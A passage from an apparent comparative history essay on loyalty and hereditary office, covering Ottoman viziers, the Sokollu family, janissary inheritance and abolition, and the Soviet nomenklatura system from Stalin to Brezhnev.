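| Ibrahim | 1523–36 | Captive, then a gift to Süleyman | Execution |
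| Ayas | 1536–39 | Levy, Albania | Death from plague |
| Lutfi | 1539–41 | Levy, Albania | Dismissal |
| Süleyman the Eunuch | 1541–44 | Palace eunuch, probably Hungarian | Dismissal |
| Rüstem | 1544–53, 1555–61 | Arrived young from near Sarajevo | Dismissal, return, natural death |
| Ahmed | 1553–55 | Palace school; Albanian | Execution |
| Semiz Ali | 1561–65 | Levy, Herzegovina | Natural death |
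| Sokollu Mehmed | 1565–79 | Levy, Bosnia | Assassination |

Atçıl argues that these men depended on the dynasty more than any scholar or nobleman had, because no other court would have valued their background. Lutfi himself wrote that the sultan's servants could serve only the Ottoman house. This fits Zakharov's model, in which subordinates with few prospects elsewhere are more loyal.

The change was less complete than Atçıl's broader description of peasant boys rising through the levy suggests. Only four of the eight definitely entered that way, and not all of those came from humble families. Sokollu had a rich uncle in the church and claimed descent from Serbian princes. The palace school also admitted some boys from outside the levy throughout its history. Atçıl estimates that the system worked in roughly its pure form for only about fifty years, in the first half of the sixteenth century.

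### Dismissal, execution and confiscation

A successful servant could own land and slaves and run a large household, but he still belonged to the sultan. The sultan could dismiss or execute him without a trial and take his estate when he lost favor or died. These powers were meant to keep him from becoming independent of the throne.

Promises from the sultan gave officials little protection. When Ahmed became grand vizier in 1553, Süleyman promised not to dismiss him. Two years later Süleyman had him beheaded. According to Atçıl, the sultan's wife Hurrem and daughter Mihrimah wanted Mihrimah's husband, Rüstem, back in office. On this account, Süleyman's family ties helped decide who governed.

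Sultans also controlled their servants by marrying them to princesses. Mustafa Âlî says that Süleyman began the custom of making his viziers royal sons-in-law, though several of the earlier noble viziers had married into the dynasty. Such a marriage gave a servant powerful relatives whose position depended on the sultan. It also disrupted any family he already had, since custom required him to divorce his existing wives.

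Like the mamluks in Cairo, officials could shelter some of their wealth in religious endowments. Sokollu founded several and appointed his father to manage one in Bosnia.

### Sokollu Mehmed and his relatives

*From Bajo to Sokullu Mehmed Pasha* (Mısır, 2026) traces Sokollu's connections with about five hundred people, beginning with his family in the Bosnian village of Sokolovići. The family hid the boy, then called Bajo, when the levy officer came, and the boy's uncle offered a bribe. The officer refused and persuaded them that a boy in the sultan's service could bring his family honor and profit. They had reason to believe him, because a relative named Hüsrev had already entered the service through the levy and was on his way to becoming a vizier. Sokollu later told a Venetian ambassador that he had been eighteen at the time and had sung in church.

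Sokollu apparently had no contact with his family while he was at school. After becoming the sultan's sword-bearer, he asked a tax collector in Bosnia to bring them to Istanbul. His mother refused to go at first and kept her youngest son with her. His father came with another son and a cousin, who pretended to be the youngest brother. Süleyman met the boys and approved their admission to a palace school, so Sokollu was not breaking any rule. Both of his real brothers died young. When Sokollu learned that Mustafa, the boy posing as his youngest brother, was really a cousin, he demanded to know why nobody had told him but promised to go on treating Mustafa as a brother. Mustafa governed Buda, the main Ottoman province in Hungary, for about twelve years.

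Mısır counts seventeen members of the family, by blood or marriage, who held thirty-five high offices between them. Ten governed districts, fourteen governed provinces and seven became viziers, and the same man often appears in several of these groups. The count includes Sokollu himself and another grand vizier who can only have reached that office after Sokollu's death, so it overstates how many people he placed. The total is still large for a system that was supposed to separate officials from their relatives.

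Sokollu's Christian relatives may have done well too. In 1557, when he was third vizier, the government restored the Serbian patriarchate at Peć, and men named Sokolović led it for the next thirty years. Sources disagree on whether the first was his brother, cousin or nephew. Mısır accepts that they were related but thinks the government mainly wanted Serbian support near the Habsburg frontier. Demirel (2025), in *Career Trajectories of Ottoman Pashas of Buda*, leaves them out of the family tree because no Ottoman document or chronicle mentions any Christian Sokollus.

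The Ottoman historians Mustafa Âlî and Ibrahim Peçevî defended Sokollu's appointment of his relatives. Âlî thought most of them deserved their posts, and Peçevî wrote that even Sokollu's enemies admitted it. Neither historian was impartial, since Âlî had benefited from the family's patronage and Peçevî was related to the family through his mother. Their defense also doesn't account for the outsiders who never got a chance. Peçevî records the complaint that Sokollu had deprived many deserving men of office.

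Relatives did not always cooperate. Sokollu's cousin Lala Mustafa also became a vizier, and the two men competed for the same office. Foreign observers described them as bitter rivals, but they supported each other at times, and Demirel thinks historians have exaggerated the quarrel.

### Bosnians and Albanians

Men who had lost touch with their families could still look for others who spoke their language. Kunt (1974), in *Ethnic-Regional (Cins) Solidarity in the Seventeenth-Century Ottoman Establishment*, challenged the theory that the sultan's slaves were loyal because they were "without root and without ties". Kunt found that officials favored men from their own region, a pattern named after the Ottoman word *cins*, meaning kind or stock. Albanians and Bosnians in particular formed a western group opposed to easterners from the Caucasus and eastern Anatolia. Kunt also noted bonds between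 men who had trained under the same tutor or served in the same corps, similar to those among mamluks.

Demirel traces this solidarity back to the sixteenth century and finds Bosnians and Albanians on opposite sides. Mustafa Âlî wrote openly that when the grand vizier was Bosnian, Bosnians on the council rose day by day, and that an Albanian grand vizier likewise promoted his own friends and townsmen.

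Government registers record some of the favors. In 1560 Sokollu obtained a raise of 20,000 silver coins for his cousin Mustafa, who had just become governor of Klis, in Dalmatia. In the 1570s Mustafa and another cousin, Ferhad, recommended relatives of two dead Bosnian grand viziers, Rüstem and Semiz Ali, for land grants. Because the Sokollus had quarreled with both men, Demirel thinks shared origins help to explain the favors.

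This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ferhad was governor of Bosnia when he made his recommendations, so we would expect many of the people he recommended to be Bosnian. To show that he preferred Bosnians, we would need to know whom he turned down, or whom a governor from elsewhere would have promoted while holding the same post. Demirel also suggests that the family wanted to widen its influence in Bosnia, which explains the favors equally well.

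The feud with the Albanians was also partly a family quarrel. In 1559 Lala Mustafa executed Ayas Pasha, an Albanian governor accused of helping a rebel prince escape. Ayas was the elder brother of Koca Sinan, who later became grand vizier. In 1590 mutineers in Buda killed Ferhad, by then its governor, and a relative of Sinan's replaced him. Mustafa Âlî claims that Sinan had privately asked an officer whether anyone there could send Ferhad a musket ball. Âlî hated Sinan and filled his history with insults about Albanians, so his report of a secret conversation is poor evidence. Even if Sinan arranged the killing, he may have been avenging his brother.

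### How far the networks depended on the sultan

Süleyman's death during the siege of Szigetvár in Hungary in 1566 gave Sokollu a chance to turn against the heir. Instead, he hid the death from the army until Süleyman's son Selim could take over. The mamluks of Cairo had killed their dead master's heir in 1250, but Sokollu had much less reason to do so. He had fought for Selim in a civil war against Selim's brother and had married Selim's daughter, so he could expect to do well under him. He also could not expect to become sultan himself, as a freed slave could in Cairo, because the throne in Istanbul belonged to the Ottoman family. In the loyalty condition, Sokollu had a high L and a low G.

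Selim left most of the government to Sokollu. His son Murad III, who succeeded him in 1574, had his own advisers and gradually broke up Sokollu's following. In 1576 the government ordered Mustafa, in Buda, to stop recommending raises for men who had stayed at home during campaigns. Two years later it executed him on the pretext that he was to blame for a gunpowder store explosion caused by lightning. Murad also confiscated the revenues of twenty-four of Sokollu's associates and gave them poorer lands in exchange. Sokollu remained grand vizier until an assassin killed him in 1579, and nobody has established who was behind it.

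The purge is the best evidence that such networks still depended on the sultan's favor. Mustafa had commanded a frontier province for over a decade, but neither his post nor his relatives could save him. Murad was also lucky that several other senior officials died in the same few years, leaving him posts to fill.

The janissaries were harder to control because they were armed and lived together. They killed a grand vizier in 1481, after Mehmed II's death, and by the late sixteenth century some of their sons were entering the corps. Murad also did not remove the Sokollus completely. Sokollu's son Hasan continued to govern provinces after his father's death and later became a vizier.

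## How Ottoman office became hereditary again, 1566 to 1826

Murad III broke up Sokollu's following, but neither he nor his successors could do the same to the janissaries, because they numbered in the tens of thousands and had guns. During the seventeenth century the corps became largely hereditary, while leading viziers built households that supplied the government with officials.

### Wives, sons and outsiders

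In principle, a janissary could not marry until he retired. The *Laws of the Janissaries*, an anonymous guide to the corps from 1606, records this old rule, but its author claimed to be the third generation of his family to serve. In a chapter of *The Janissaries*, edited by Spyropoulos (2025), the historian Linda Darling notes that court records mention janissaries living in villages with their families as early as the start of the fifteenth century. Later janissaries could marry with special permission. Popular accounts give different dates for the end of the ban, probably because it ended gradually.

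The corps at first let janissaries' sons work only on the boats that carried firewood to Istanbul. Later the sons could train as soldiers, a change historians often date to the reign of Selim I (1512–20). There is better evidence from the 1560s. When Selim II took the throne in 1566, he brought Anatolian peasants from his own army into the corps. He then ordered that janissaries' sons and brothers in Syria be enlisted for a war in Yemen, and the governor of Buda asked for a similar order.

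Reform writers of the next century blamed specific people for letting in outsiders. Koçi Bey, a palace servant recruited through the levy, wrote in 1630 that the trouble began with entertainers at a circumcision feast for the sultan's sons in 1582. Elsewhere in the work he blamed firefighters, a general in 1584, and another in 1594.

Darling checked these stories against 61 pay registers from 1526 to 1687. Clerks usually wrote a man's father's name after his own. If the father was not a Muslim, they wrote "Abdullah", meaning servant of God, or the place where officers had levied the boy. Darling used these names to estimate how many janissaries came from Muslim families. About 40 percent already had Muslim fathers before 1580, and she did not find the jump she expected around that year. The average passed 50 percent after 1590, 60 percent after 1626, 70 percent after 1638 and 80 percent after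 1661.

If Darling has interpreted the names correctly, a large part of the corps were not levied Christians, even under Süleyman. The names are weaker evidence of inheritance, because the clerks did not record whether a father was a janissary or a farmer. Yannis Spyropoulos, the editor of the collection, suggested to Darling that most of these men were janissaries' sons. She doubts this for the earliest registers, because janissaries would not have had enough sons to fill nearly half the corps.

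The evidence for inheritance is much stronger by the mid-seventeenth century. Hülya Canbakal and Aysel Yıldız report in the same collection that janissaries' sons supplied roughly 80 percent of the corps's manpower in 1646–49 and 90 percent in the 1670s. Levied boys traditionally entered the corps as novices, but novices supplied only 3.3 percent in the first period and 0.4 percent in the second. Some of the supposed sons may have been impostors, since outsiders could bribe their way in or take over a dead man's pay.

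The government largely abandoned the levy in the 1630s. It still held occasional levies until around 1700, but by then they made little difference to the army.

### More soldiers and worse pay

| Date | Size of the corps | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| 1527 | 7,883 | Soldiers and novices |
| Mid-sixteenth century | About 13,000 | Janissaries |
| Early seventeenth century | 35,000, then 40,000 | Janissaries |
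| 1660 | 53,849 | Soldiers and novices |
| About 1779 | About 132,000 | Everyone on the payroll |

If the shares in Darling's registers held for the whole corps, about 3,200 janissaries had Muslim fathers in 1527 and at least 37,700 did in 1660. Sons of Muslim fathers would then account for at least three quarters of the corps's growth between those years.

War was the government's main reason for wanting more men. Gülay Yılmaz (2011), in *The Economic and Social Roles of Janissaries*, explains that the Ottomans were fighting expensive wars against Iran and the Habsburgs, and that firearms favored large armies of men who needed only brief training. A levied boy took years to train. Frontier garrisons often needed soldiers at once, and Darling thinks janissaries' sons were the obvious choice because they had grown up with the customs of the corps. With so many volunteers, the government also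 had less reason to take boys whose parents might hide them.

In 1585–86 the government reduced the silver in the coins it used to pay its soldiers, and the currency remained unstable until the 1640s. Many janissaries could not live on their wages, so they became artisans, merchants or moneylenders. Some grew rich while others lived in slum-like barracks. Whole regiments also went into business, and in the later seventeenth century some of their charitable funds lent money and traded in coffee and slaves.

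A place in the corps was still worth having for a son, because it brought a wage, exemption from some taxes and the protection of armed comrades. The corps also looked after families, supporting 470 janissary orphans in 1543 and 1,000 in 1589.

By the eighteenth century, many people had the privileges of a janissary without being soldiers. People bought and sold pay tickets, which entitled the holder to a janissary's wage. Baron de Tott, a diplomat and officer who knew the Ottoman army well, wrote in 1784 that 400,000 men drew pay but barely 20,000 turned up to fight. He was probably guessing, although Ottoman officials made similar estimates.

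Officers also enrolled civilians unofficially. According to an imperial edict of 1709, officers in Damascus had illegally admitted two peasants, and fifteen of the peasants' relatives then refused to pay taxes because they were "relatives of Janissaries". The levy had been meant to separate a recruit from his family, but now one man's enlistment could bring privileges to all his relatives.

### The households of viziers and pashas

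High officials had long kept their own servants and soldiers, but their households became much more important from the late sixteenth century. Bekar (2019), in *The rise of the Köprülü family*, explains that the government encouraged this because its own troops could not deal with both unrest in Anatolia and the Habsburg threat. The households copied the palace on a smaller scale, with pages in an inner court and guards and other staff in an outer one. In 1670–71 the governor of Diyarbekir had 125 guards and 220 lower-ranking outdoor servants. The grand vizier Fazıl Ahmed Köprülü had about a thousand pages with him on campaign in 1672.

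These households trained men for government. As Faroqhi (1989) explains in *An Ulama Grandee and His Household*, a patron might bring up former slaves, young relatives and other dependents, then find them posts where they could warn him of danger. Such warnings were valuable because viziers often lost their lives. The practice also left part of the sultan's staff owing their careers to a patron rather than to the sultan.

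According to Bekar, a 1974 study by the historian Rifaat Abou-El-Haj of appointments between 1683 and 1703 found that men who had grown up in or joined the households of viziers and pashas increasingly filled vacancies in place of trained bureaucrats. In *Review Article* (1986), Abou-El-Haj described reconstructing the careers of about 2,000 officials from some 20,000 entries in registers and chronicles, covering 1660 to the early 1700s.

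Households included slaves and clients as well as relatives, so the growing number of appointees from households does not measure how many officials inherited their posts. A vizier could also make a client a relative by marrying him to his daughter.

The Köprülü family did this very successfully. Its founder, Köprülü Mehmed, had come from Albania as a levied boy and worked as a palace cook, according to Fehmi Yılmaz's *The Life of Köprülüzade Fazıl Mustafa Pasha and His Reforms*. He became grand vizier in 1656, in old age. When he died in 1661, his son Fazıl Ahmed succeeded him and held the office until his own death in 1676. The next grand vizier, Kara Mustafa, had entered the household very young, served as Köprülü Mehmed's sword-bearer and married his daughter Saliha. Another of Köprülü Mehmed's sons, Fazıl Mustafa, was grand vizier from 1689 to 1691, and a nephew later held the office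 too.

Another of Köprülü Mehmed's daughters married Siyavuş, who had entered the household as a slave and become its steward. Two more married provincial governors who had trained in the palace. Fazıl Ahmed took his mother, brothers, uncle and cousin on campaign with him. During the siege of Candia in Crete, he ordered the execution of three officers he blamed for a naval defeat. He pardoned one of them, Abdülkadir, at the request of his own mother, who had sailed to the island on Abdülkadir's ship.

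Bekar argues that the family owed its position above all to Sultan Mehmed IV and his mother, Turhan. Kara Mustafa's execution supports this, because the household could not save him after he failed to take Vienna in 1683. But the Köprülüs remained influential, and by 1687 the sultan's favor had given them enough allies to play an important part in deposing him.

Religious scholars built similar households, though they had never come through the levy. Feyzullah Efendi, the former tutor of Sultan Mustafa II, became chief mufti, the empire's highest religious authority, and gave important posts to his sons, one of whom was a professor at a coveted college at fifteen. Resentment of Feyzullah helped set off the rebellion that removed Mustafa in 1703. Feyzullah and his eldest son died violently in its aftermath, and the government banished the family to Bursa. By 1730 his descendants were back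 in Istanbul and again held important religious posts.

### Soldiers against sultans

In May 1622 the seventeen-year-old Sultan Osman II was about to leave Istanbul on a pilgrimage to Mecca. *The Second Ottoman Empire* (Tezcan, 2010) recounts that most of the soldiers and jurists suspected the journey was a cover for plans that would hurt them. The day after the sultan's tents were due to cross the Bosporus, his opponents put his uncle Mustafa on the throne, and the following evening Osman's captors strangled him in a fortress.

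Like Turanshah in Egypt, Osman had frightened soldiers who had a great deal to lose. The janissaries were dangerous even before their places became hereditary, and had killed a grand vizier in 1481. But by Osman's time more of them had families and businesses in Istanbul, and so had reason to fear a sultan who might do without them.

Six of the ten reigns between 1603 and 1703 ended with the sultan's removal. The soldiers usually acted with jurists, who gave the depositions a legal justification. Some of these jurists also came from powerful families, and one family helped remove sultans in three successive generations. Abdürrahim issued the legal opinion that justified killing Sultan İbrahim in 1648. In 1687, Abdürrahim's son Mehmed was the first to agree when the grand mufti asked whether to depose İbrahim's son, Mehmed IV. In 1703, Abdürrahim's grandson Yahya helped depose Mehmed IV's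 son, Mustafa II.

The rebels always replaced a sultan with another member of the Ottoman family, rather than with one of their own officers, as happened in Cairo. This kept the dynasty secure but gave its individual members little protection.

### The abolition of the janissaries

The janissaries' privileges also gave them a reason to oppose new armies. In 1807 they rebelled in Istanbul against Selim III, who had built up a separate force on European lines. The next year the grand vizier Alemdar Mustafa tried to buy pay tickets back from people who held them illegally. He offered half a ticket's market price in cash, or a new salary worth half as much. Within ten days the treasury had collected tickets worth 100,000 silver coins. When fighting later broke out between Alemdar's troops and the janissaries, janissary officers shouted at ticket holders who took most of the corps's pay but stood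 by.

Mahmud II, who became sultan that year, also attacked the janissaries' allies in the provinces. The governor of Izmir, Katibzade Mehmed, had close ties to the janissaries. Two of his brothers ran the city's customs offices, a third was a leading local notable and a fourth was the deputy judge. Gülay Tulasoğlu, in the collection Spyropoulos edited, describes how the government had Mehmed killed in 1816. About 1,500 people fled the city that night. The authorities then imposed new controls on the inns, coffeehouses and porters they associated with the janissaries.

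In June 1826 the janissaries in Istanbul revolted against Sultan Mahmud's new drilled troops. Artillery loyal to Mahmud shelled their barracks, and he abolished the corps. Officials seized the regiments' money and property. Some janissaries had sided with Mahmud and later served in his new army.

The Janissary corps gained influence by admitting traders, investors and relatives, which helped it resist taxes and reforms for generations. But many of these newcomers had joined for wages or protection and were unwilling to die for the corps, so Sultan Mahmud II had fewer determined opponents than there were men on its payroll.

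### Decay or limited government?

Ottoman reform writers described these changes as decay, and historians long agreed with them. Abou-El-Haj objects that the writers were taking sides in a struggle for power. One of them, Koçi Bey, prepared versions of his treatise for two sultans. He wanted to put the sultan back at the center of government and praised a golden age he had never lived through.

Some reformers did not object to inherited positions as such. Ottoman cavalrymen lived on grants of local tax revenue called timars, and an official writing in the 1570s advised the sultan to give these only to former holders and their sons. Darling (2014), in *Nasihatnameler, İcmal Defterleri, and the Timar-Holding Ottoman Elite*, compared such complaints with registers of the grants and found that holders' sons had never been a majority. Koçi Bey wanted to protect the levy and the earlier official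 wanted to protect cavalry families, but both proposals would have reduced competition from newcomers.

Tezcan calls the period from 1580 to 1826 the "second empire" and rejects the idea that it was one of decay. He argues that soldiers and jurists were developing an unwritten understanding of what a sultan could do and when they could remove him. He asks why historians treat the execution of Charles I of England in 1649 as a step toward limited government but the killing of Sultan İbrahim in 1648 as a sign of decline. As artisans and other men of modest means bought their way into the janissaries, the corps came to resemble the wider population. Adolphus Slade, a nineteenth-century British naval officer, compared it to a chamber of deputies.

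The comparison is limited because the janissaries held no elections and could not pass laws. They also protected outsiders unreliably. In 1742 janissary guards rescued the servant of a Jewish agent of their corps from the grand vizier's men. But in 1811, when an Armenian miller who had seized some tobacco called on the 31st regiment to defend him, bystanders beat him after realizing he was a Christian, and the sultan ordered his execution.

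Tezcan's term "proto-democratization" therefore goes too far. *A Second Ottoman Empire*, a blog essay on the book, also finds the term too modern but accepts that power no longer flowed only from the palace. The idea of legal limits may be older than Tezcan's second empire. Hüseyin Yılmaz (2015), in *Containing Sultanic Authority*, cites a story in which Selim I tried to act against the law of the state and rebuked his grand vizier for objecting. The surviving version comes from a janissary law book written about a century later, so it is better evidence for what people believed then than for what Selim did.

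Tezcan is more convincing about politics than about war. Six depositions in a century, several supported by senior jurists, were a real check on the sultan. But if de Tott was even roughly right that only one paid janissary in twenty went to war, the reformers' complaint about the army was also justified. Janissaries' families and businesses gave them reasons both to resist the sultan and to stay home from war.

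### Did the dynasty need the levy?

The Ottoman dynasty kept the throne until 1922, about two centuries after the last levies and nearly three after the government stopped relying on them, so it could survive without the levy. The levy may still have helped the sultans when their power was growing, by giving them soldiers and ministers from outside the old Muslim families.

Darling's registers weaken this argument for ordinary soldiers, many of whom came from Muslim families even in the 1520s. The argument is stronger for the highest offices. Several of Süleyman's grand viziers had come through the levy, and they had much less independent support than the Çandarlıs. Later viziers built up their own support, but even the Köprülüs had to govern through the Ottoman family.

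The seventeenth-century janissaries may also have helped the dynasty because a man with a wage, a tax exemption and a place for his son had good reason to preserve the state that provided them, even if he wanted a different sultan. In terms of the loyalty condition, he could gain much more from loyalty to the system than from loyalty to the sultan himself, which brought him very little. This would help explain why the dynasty lasted, but so would rivalry among the European powers, which made it harder for any one of them to take over the empire.

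Individual sultans became less secure. The seven reigns between 1451 and 1603 lasted an average of nearly 22 years, but over the next century the average fell to ten. The spread of hereditary places among the janissaries may have contributed, but so did a change in the succession. Earlier sultans had often killed their brothers, whereas seventeenth-century rebels could replace a sultan with another prince from the palace, though in three of the six depositions the new sultan was still a child. The first three depositions, in 1618, 1622 and 1623, came before the government had largely abandoned the levy, so its abandonment cannot have caused them.

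## The Soviet nomenklatura: appointment by party list, 1923 to 1985

The Ottoman sultans took boys from their parents, yet the army eventually filled with janissaries' sons. The Soviet Communist Party let its officials keep their families and relied instead on its power to appoint and remove the holders of every important post in the country.

### Lists of posts and lists of people

The party came out of the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution with too few experienced members to run a state. Under party rules, local organizations elected the secretaries who headed their committees. Lewin (2003), in *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948*, explains that when a place badly needed a secretary during the civil war, the leadership sent one and the local members promptly elected him. This practice continued after the emergency ended.

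In April 1923 a party congress told the Central Committee, the party's leading body between congresses, to choose senior officials for the state and the economy as well as the party. The work went to its assignment department, Uchraspred, which had already placed more than 10,000 people in 1922. The department drew up lists of posts that needed central approval and kept records of people who might fill them. "Nomenklatura" at first meant the list of posts, then the whole appointment procedure, and eventually the officials themselves.

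Each level of the party had its own list. The Central Committee's list covered ministers, ambassadors, newspaper editors and directors of major factories. It also covered army officers down to the rank of division commander, according to *Elites in Soviet and post-Soviet societies* (Matonyte, 2002). Regional and district committees controlled lesser posts, and ministries had lists too. In 1947 the Moscow city party committee had 4,309 posts on its list. The committee's leaders approved appointments to 2,727 of them, its personnel department negotiated another 708, and the remaining 874 needed final approval from the Central Committee.

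Estimates of the system's size differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Most important posts on the Central Committee's lists | 1926 | 641 |
| Nominally elected posts that needed central approval | 1926 | 894 |
| All posts on the Central Committee's list | 1946 | 41,883 |
| Posts on all party and state lists | Late 1940s | More than 1 million |
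| Voslensky's estimate of the whole nomenklatura | Published in the 1980s | About 750,000 |

The first four figures come from the archives Lewin used. Michael Voslensky, a Soviet historian who had moved to the West, had to work without them. His lower figure may still be reasonable for his own time, because the party shortened its lists in the 1960s (Harasymiw 1969, *Nomenklatura*). If each official had a family of four, Voslensky's estimate would come to three million people, or a little over 1 percent of the population. Snegovaya and Petrov (2022) put the share at 1 to 3 percent.

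Lists could also grow or shrink for administrative reasons. Between 1953 and 1974, Lithuania's list fell from 4,584 people to 1,873, while neighboring Latvia's roughly doubled to 4,025. Latvia's need for officials had not doubled, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many people held power.

### How appointments helped Stalin

Stalin became general secretary, the head of the party's central staff, in 1922. According to the New World Encyclopedia, his attention to appointments earned him the nickname "Comrade File Cabinet". He told the 1923 congress that he wanted officials who could understand directives, accept them as their own and carry them out. Lewin points out that this gave officials no part in choosing policy. It also implied that if a policy failed, the people carrying it out were to blame.

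Control of appointments helped a general secretary keep his own post through what Remington, Yakovlev and colleagues (2020), in *Career Trajectories of Regional Officials*, call the "circular flow of power":

1. The general secretary and his staff chose the regional party secretaries.
2. The regional secretaries controlled the selection of delegates to party congresses.
3. The congress approved a prepared list of Central Committee members.
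4. The Central Committee formally elected the general secretary and the Politburo, the small group that governed the country.

The general secretary chose much of what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition, the group that kept him in power. But he also depended on the regional secretaries, and if enough of them turned against him, the same procedure could remove him, as happened to Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

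Stalin's staff probably could not check every official's personal loyalty in the 1920s. Party members complained in 1926 that the assignment department resembled a labor exchange, with crowds waiting in the corridors for jobs and travel passes. One speaker said almost all the party's activists had changed places within two years. Still, officials who owed their promotion to the central staff had good reason to support whoever ran it.

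### An appointment in Krasnodar

At the start of 1966 Krasnodar, a large farming region in southern Russia, needed a new first secretary, the region's most powerful official. The regional committee had the formal right to elect one, but the post was on the Central Committee's list, so the decision belonged to Moscow.

Under the usual procedure, staff in Moscow looked through the personal files of possible candidates. Each file recorded an official's career, and the official's superiors had to add a full assessment at least once a year. The staff then sent a name to the Central Committee's secretaries and, for a post this important, to the Politburo.

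The choice for Krasnodar was Grigory Zolotukhin, then first secretary in Tambov. *Too Much Trust* (Gorlizki 2010) describes how Ivan Kapitonov, a secretary of the Central Committee, presented him to the Krasnodar committee on January 12. Zolotukhin's file may have been excellent, but he also had useful connections. He and Kapitonov had known each other when Kapitonov ran a nearby region, and he belonged to a group of regional leaders who had inclined toward Leonid Brezhnev when Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev.

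Ministers and other heads of institutions often suggested the candidates for posts under them, and the Central Committee merely approved them. Sometimes they did not ask for approval. In June 1946, 5,697 of the officials on the Central Committee's list, about 14 percent, were working without its confirmation. Some ministries made 70 to 90 percent of their decisions about listed posts before telling the Central Committee. Its personnel staff were reluctant to challenge powerful ministers and had a great deal of paperwork. By July 1947 they kept files on 59,516 current officials and 192,039 former ones.

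### Apartments, cars and sanatoriums

A senior official's salary was only part of his reward. In 1958 a secretary of the Central Committee earned 8,000 rubles a month, while a telephone operator in the same organization earned 600 to 700. But money alone could not buy many scarce goods. Officials could obtain better apartments, official cars and country houses (dachas). They could use closed shops and special clinics, and their children went to the party's own nurseries and summer camps. For 1950 the Central Committee's medical staff expected about 17,000 requests for places in ten party sanatoriums.

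The party graded these benefits by rank, so every promotion brought a visible improvement and every demotion a loss. Citizens could leave savings and personal belongings to their children, but an official could not leave them his post, his state dacha, his driver or his pass to a closed shop. In the loyalty condition set out earlier, L was high and F was low for a senior official, because nearly everything he enjoyed came with the job.

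Officials could become dependent on whoever supplied their benefits. During and after the Second World War, ministries gave local party secretaries bonuses, built them dachas and sent their families to good sanatoriums, even though the secretaries were supposed to supervise those ministries. Alexei Kuznetsov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of personnel, called these benefits a form of bribery and said in 1946 that party organizations had to regain their independence. In 1950 Stalin had Kuznetsov shot in a purge of officials from Leningrad.

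### Workers' sons and purges

What kept Soviet families from holding on to office in the first decades was fast and often violent turnover.

After the revolution the party favored people from worker and peasant families and restricted education for the children of nobles, priests and merchants. From 1928 it also sent tens of thousands of workers and party members to technical colleges. Many of them rose quickly. Brezhnev, a worker's son born in 1906, qualified as an engineer in 1935 and became a regional party secretary four years later, at 32. A recruit did not have to cut himself off from his parents, but he owed his new position to the party because his family could not have given it to him.

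Another reason Brezhnev rose so quickly was that Stalin was killing the people above him. Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the Central Committee in 1934 had been arrested and shot, mostly in 1937 and 1938. Lewin describes a chaotic rush to promote replacements while the police arrested more officials, including some in the departments responsible for promotions. Few officials of that generation survived in office long enough to arrange for their sons to succeed them.

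Relatives also gave Stalin a way to control officials. In August 1937 the police received orders to arrest the wives of men convicted of treason, and they sent many of the children to orphanages. In 1949 they arrested the wife of Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's oldest colleagues, while Molotov remained in the Politburo. Stalin could reach his officials' families from the start, whereas al-Nasir Muhammad could punish Salar's relatives only after Salar had brought them to Egypt.

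The purges greatly reduced the value of loyalty, since a loyal official might be shot anyway. Under the loyalty condition, this should have encouraged revolt, but the police probably prevented it by making success very unlikely. An official who sounded out a colleague about removing Stalin risked being denounced, because the colleague was just as frightened.

Favoritism toward relatives continued even under Stalin. In the late 1940s, Kuznetsov's staff found managers who hired family members and covered up their incompetence. Trade and supply agencies were probably the worst, and some officials there bought and sold posts.

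### Regional leaders and their followings

Officials could build a following without relatives. In *Substate Dictatorship* (2020), Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk used party archives to study how regional leaders protected themselves against rivals, local discontent and Moscow. According to Kokosalakis's review of the book (2023), the leaders' main methods were to promote people beyond what their experience justified, so that they depended on the leader, to collect compromising information about colleagues, and to exclude opponents from political life.

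Promoting weak candidates makes sense in Zakharov's model because having few prospects elsewhere kept them loyal. The practice also meant that the party's central lists could contain men loyal first to the regional boss who had recommended them. Harasymiw cites official complaints from the 1950s and 1960s that local lists were narrowing to small circles of friends.

Gorlizki and Khlevniuk call the strongest of these leaders in Stalin's last years "substate dictators". Under Brezhnev the typical leader was a "party governor", who had to respect seniority and treat colleagues with more care. In Krasnodar, Zolotukhin waited about three years before replacing any of the region's other party secretaries, and that one was due to retire anyway. The first secretary in Kirov complained that he could only rebuke officials orally, because formal reprimands had to be decided by the committee as a whole.

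Local ties still influenced appointments. Timbora Mal'bakhov, the leader of Kabardino-Balkaria in the North Caucasus, came from the Tersk district. In 1969 a critic wrote to Moscow that people from Tersk had too much influence over him. The critic disliked Mal'bakhov, but a former colleague and friend of Mal'bakhov later conceded that "a certain group" had influenced his appointments.

In the non-Slavic republics, Moscow used a version of the Chinese rule of avoidance. The first secretary usually came from the local majority, but Moscow sent an outsider as second secretary to supervise local appointments (Grybkauskas 2020). In Lithuania this official also oversaw the party departments responsible for the courts and the KGB, the security police. Even so, Lithuanians' share of middle-ranking posts there rose from 53 percent in 1953 to 92 percent in 1986. A single outsider could report on local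 officials and block some of them, but he needed people who spoke the language and knew the place.

In the Caucasus, Moscow eventually removed whole leaderships. Siegelbaum's *Shakeup of the Republic Leaderships* recounts how a KGB officer took over the party in Azerbaijan in 1969 and the head of the security forces took over in Georgia in 1972. In Georgia, all the officials in the old leader's following also lost their posts. The networks behind the underground economy still survived.

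Gorlizki and Khlevniuk's approach treats these officials as people who calculate their chances, much as the loyalty condition does. Kokosalakis thinks it neglects what communism meant to some of them. Exclusion from political life could lead committed members to depression or even suicide, which the loss of an apartment would hardly explain.

### "Trust in cadres"

Stalin's successors stopped killing officials who fell from favor, but Khrushchev often moved and dismissed them. In 1961 he introduced party rules that required committees to replace part of their membership at each election. Officials now wanted secure careers. When Brezhnev organized Khrushchev's removal in 1964, he promised to stop arbitrary dismissals. He adopted the slogan "trust in cadres" (cadres were the party's officials), and the party dropped the compulsory turnover rules in 1966.

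Brezhnev hardly ever replaced the leaders of the republics, according to the ethnopolitics expert Emil Pain (summarized in Goble 2022, *To Oust Khrushchev, Brezhnev Promised End to Rapid Cadres Turnover*). Sharaf Rashidov, for example, ran Uzbekistan from 1959 until he died in 1983. A CIA assessment found that officials had more political, professional and personal security than any of them could remember.

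| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of Politburo members | 55 (1966) | 68 (1982) |
| Full Central Committee members aged 55 or under | 69% (1961) | 24% (1981) |
| Full Central Committee members over 65 | 4% (1961) | 37% (1981) |

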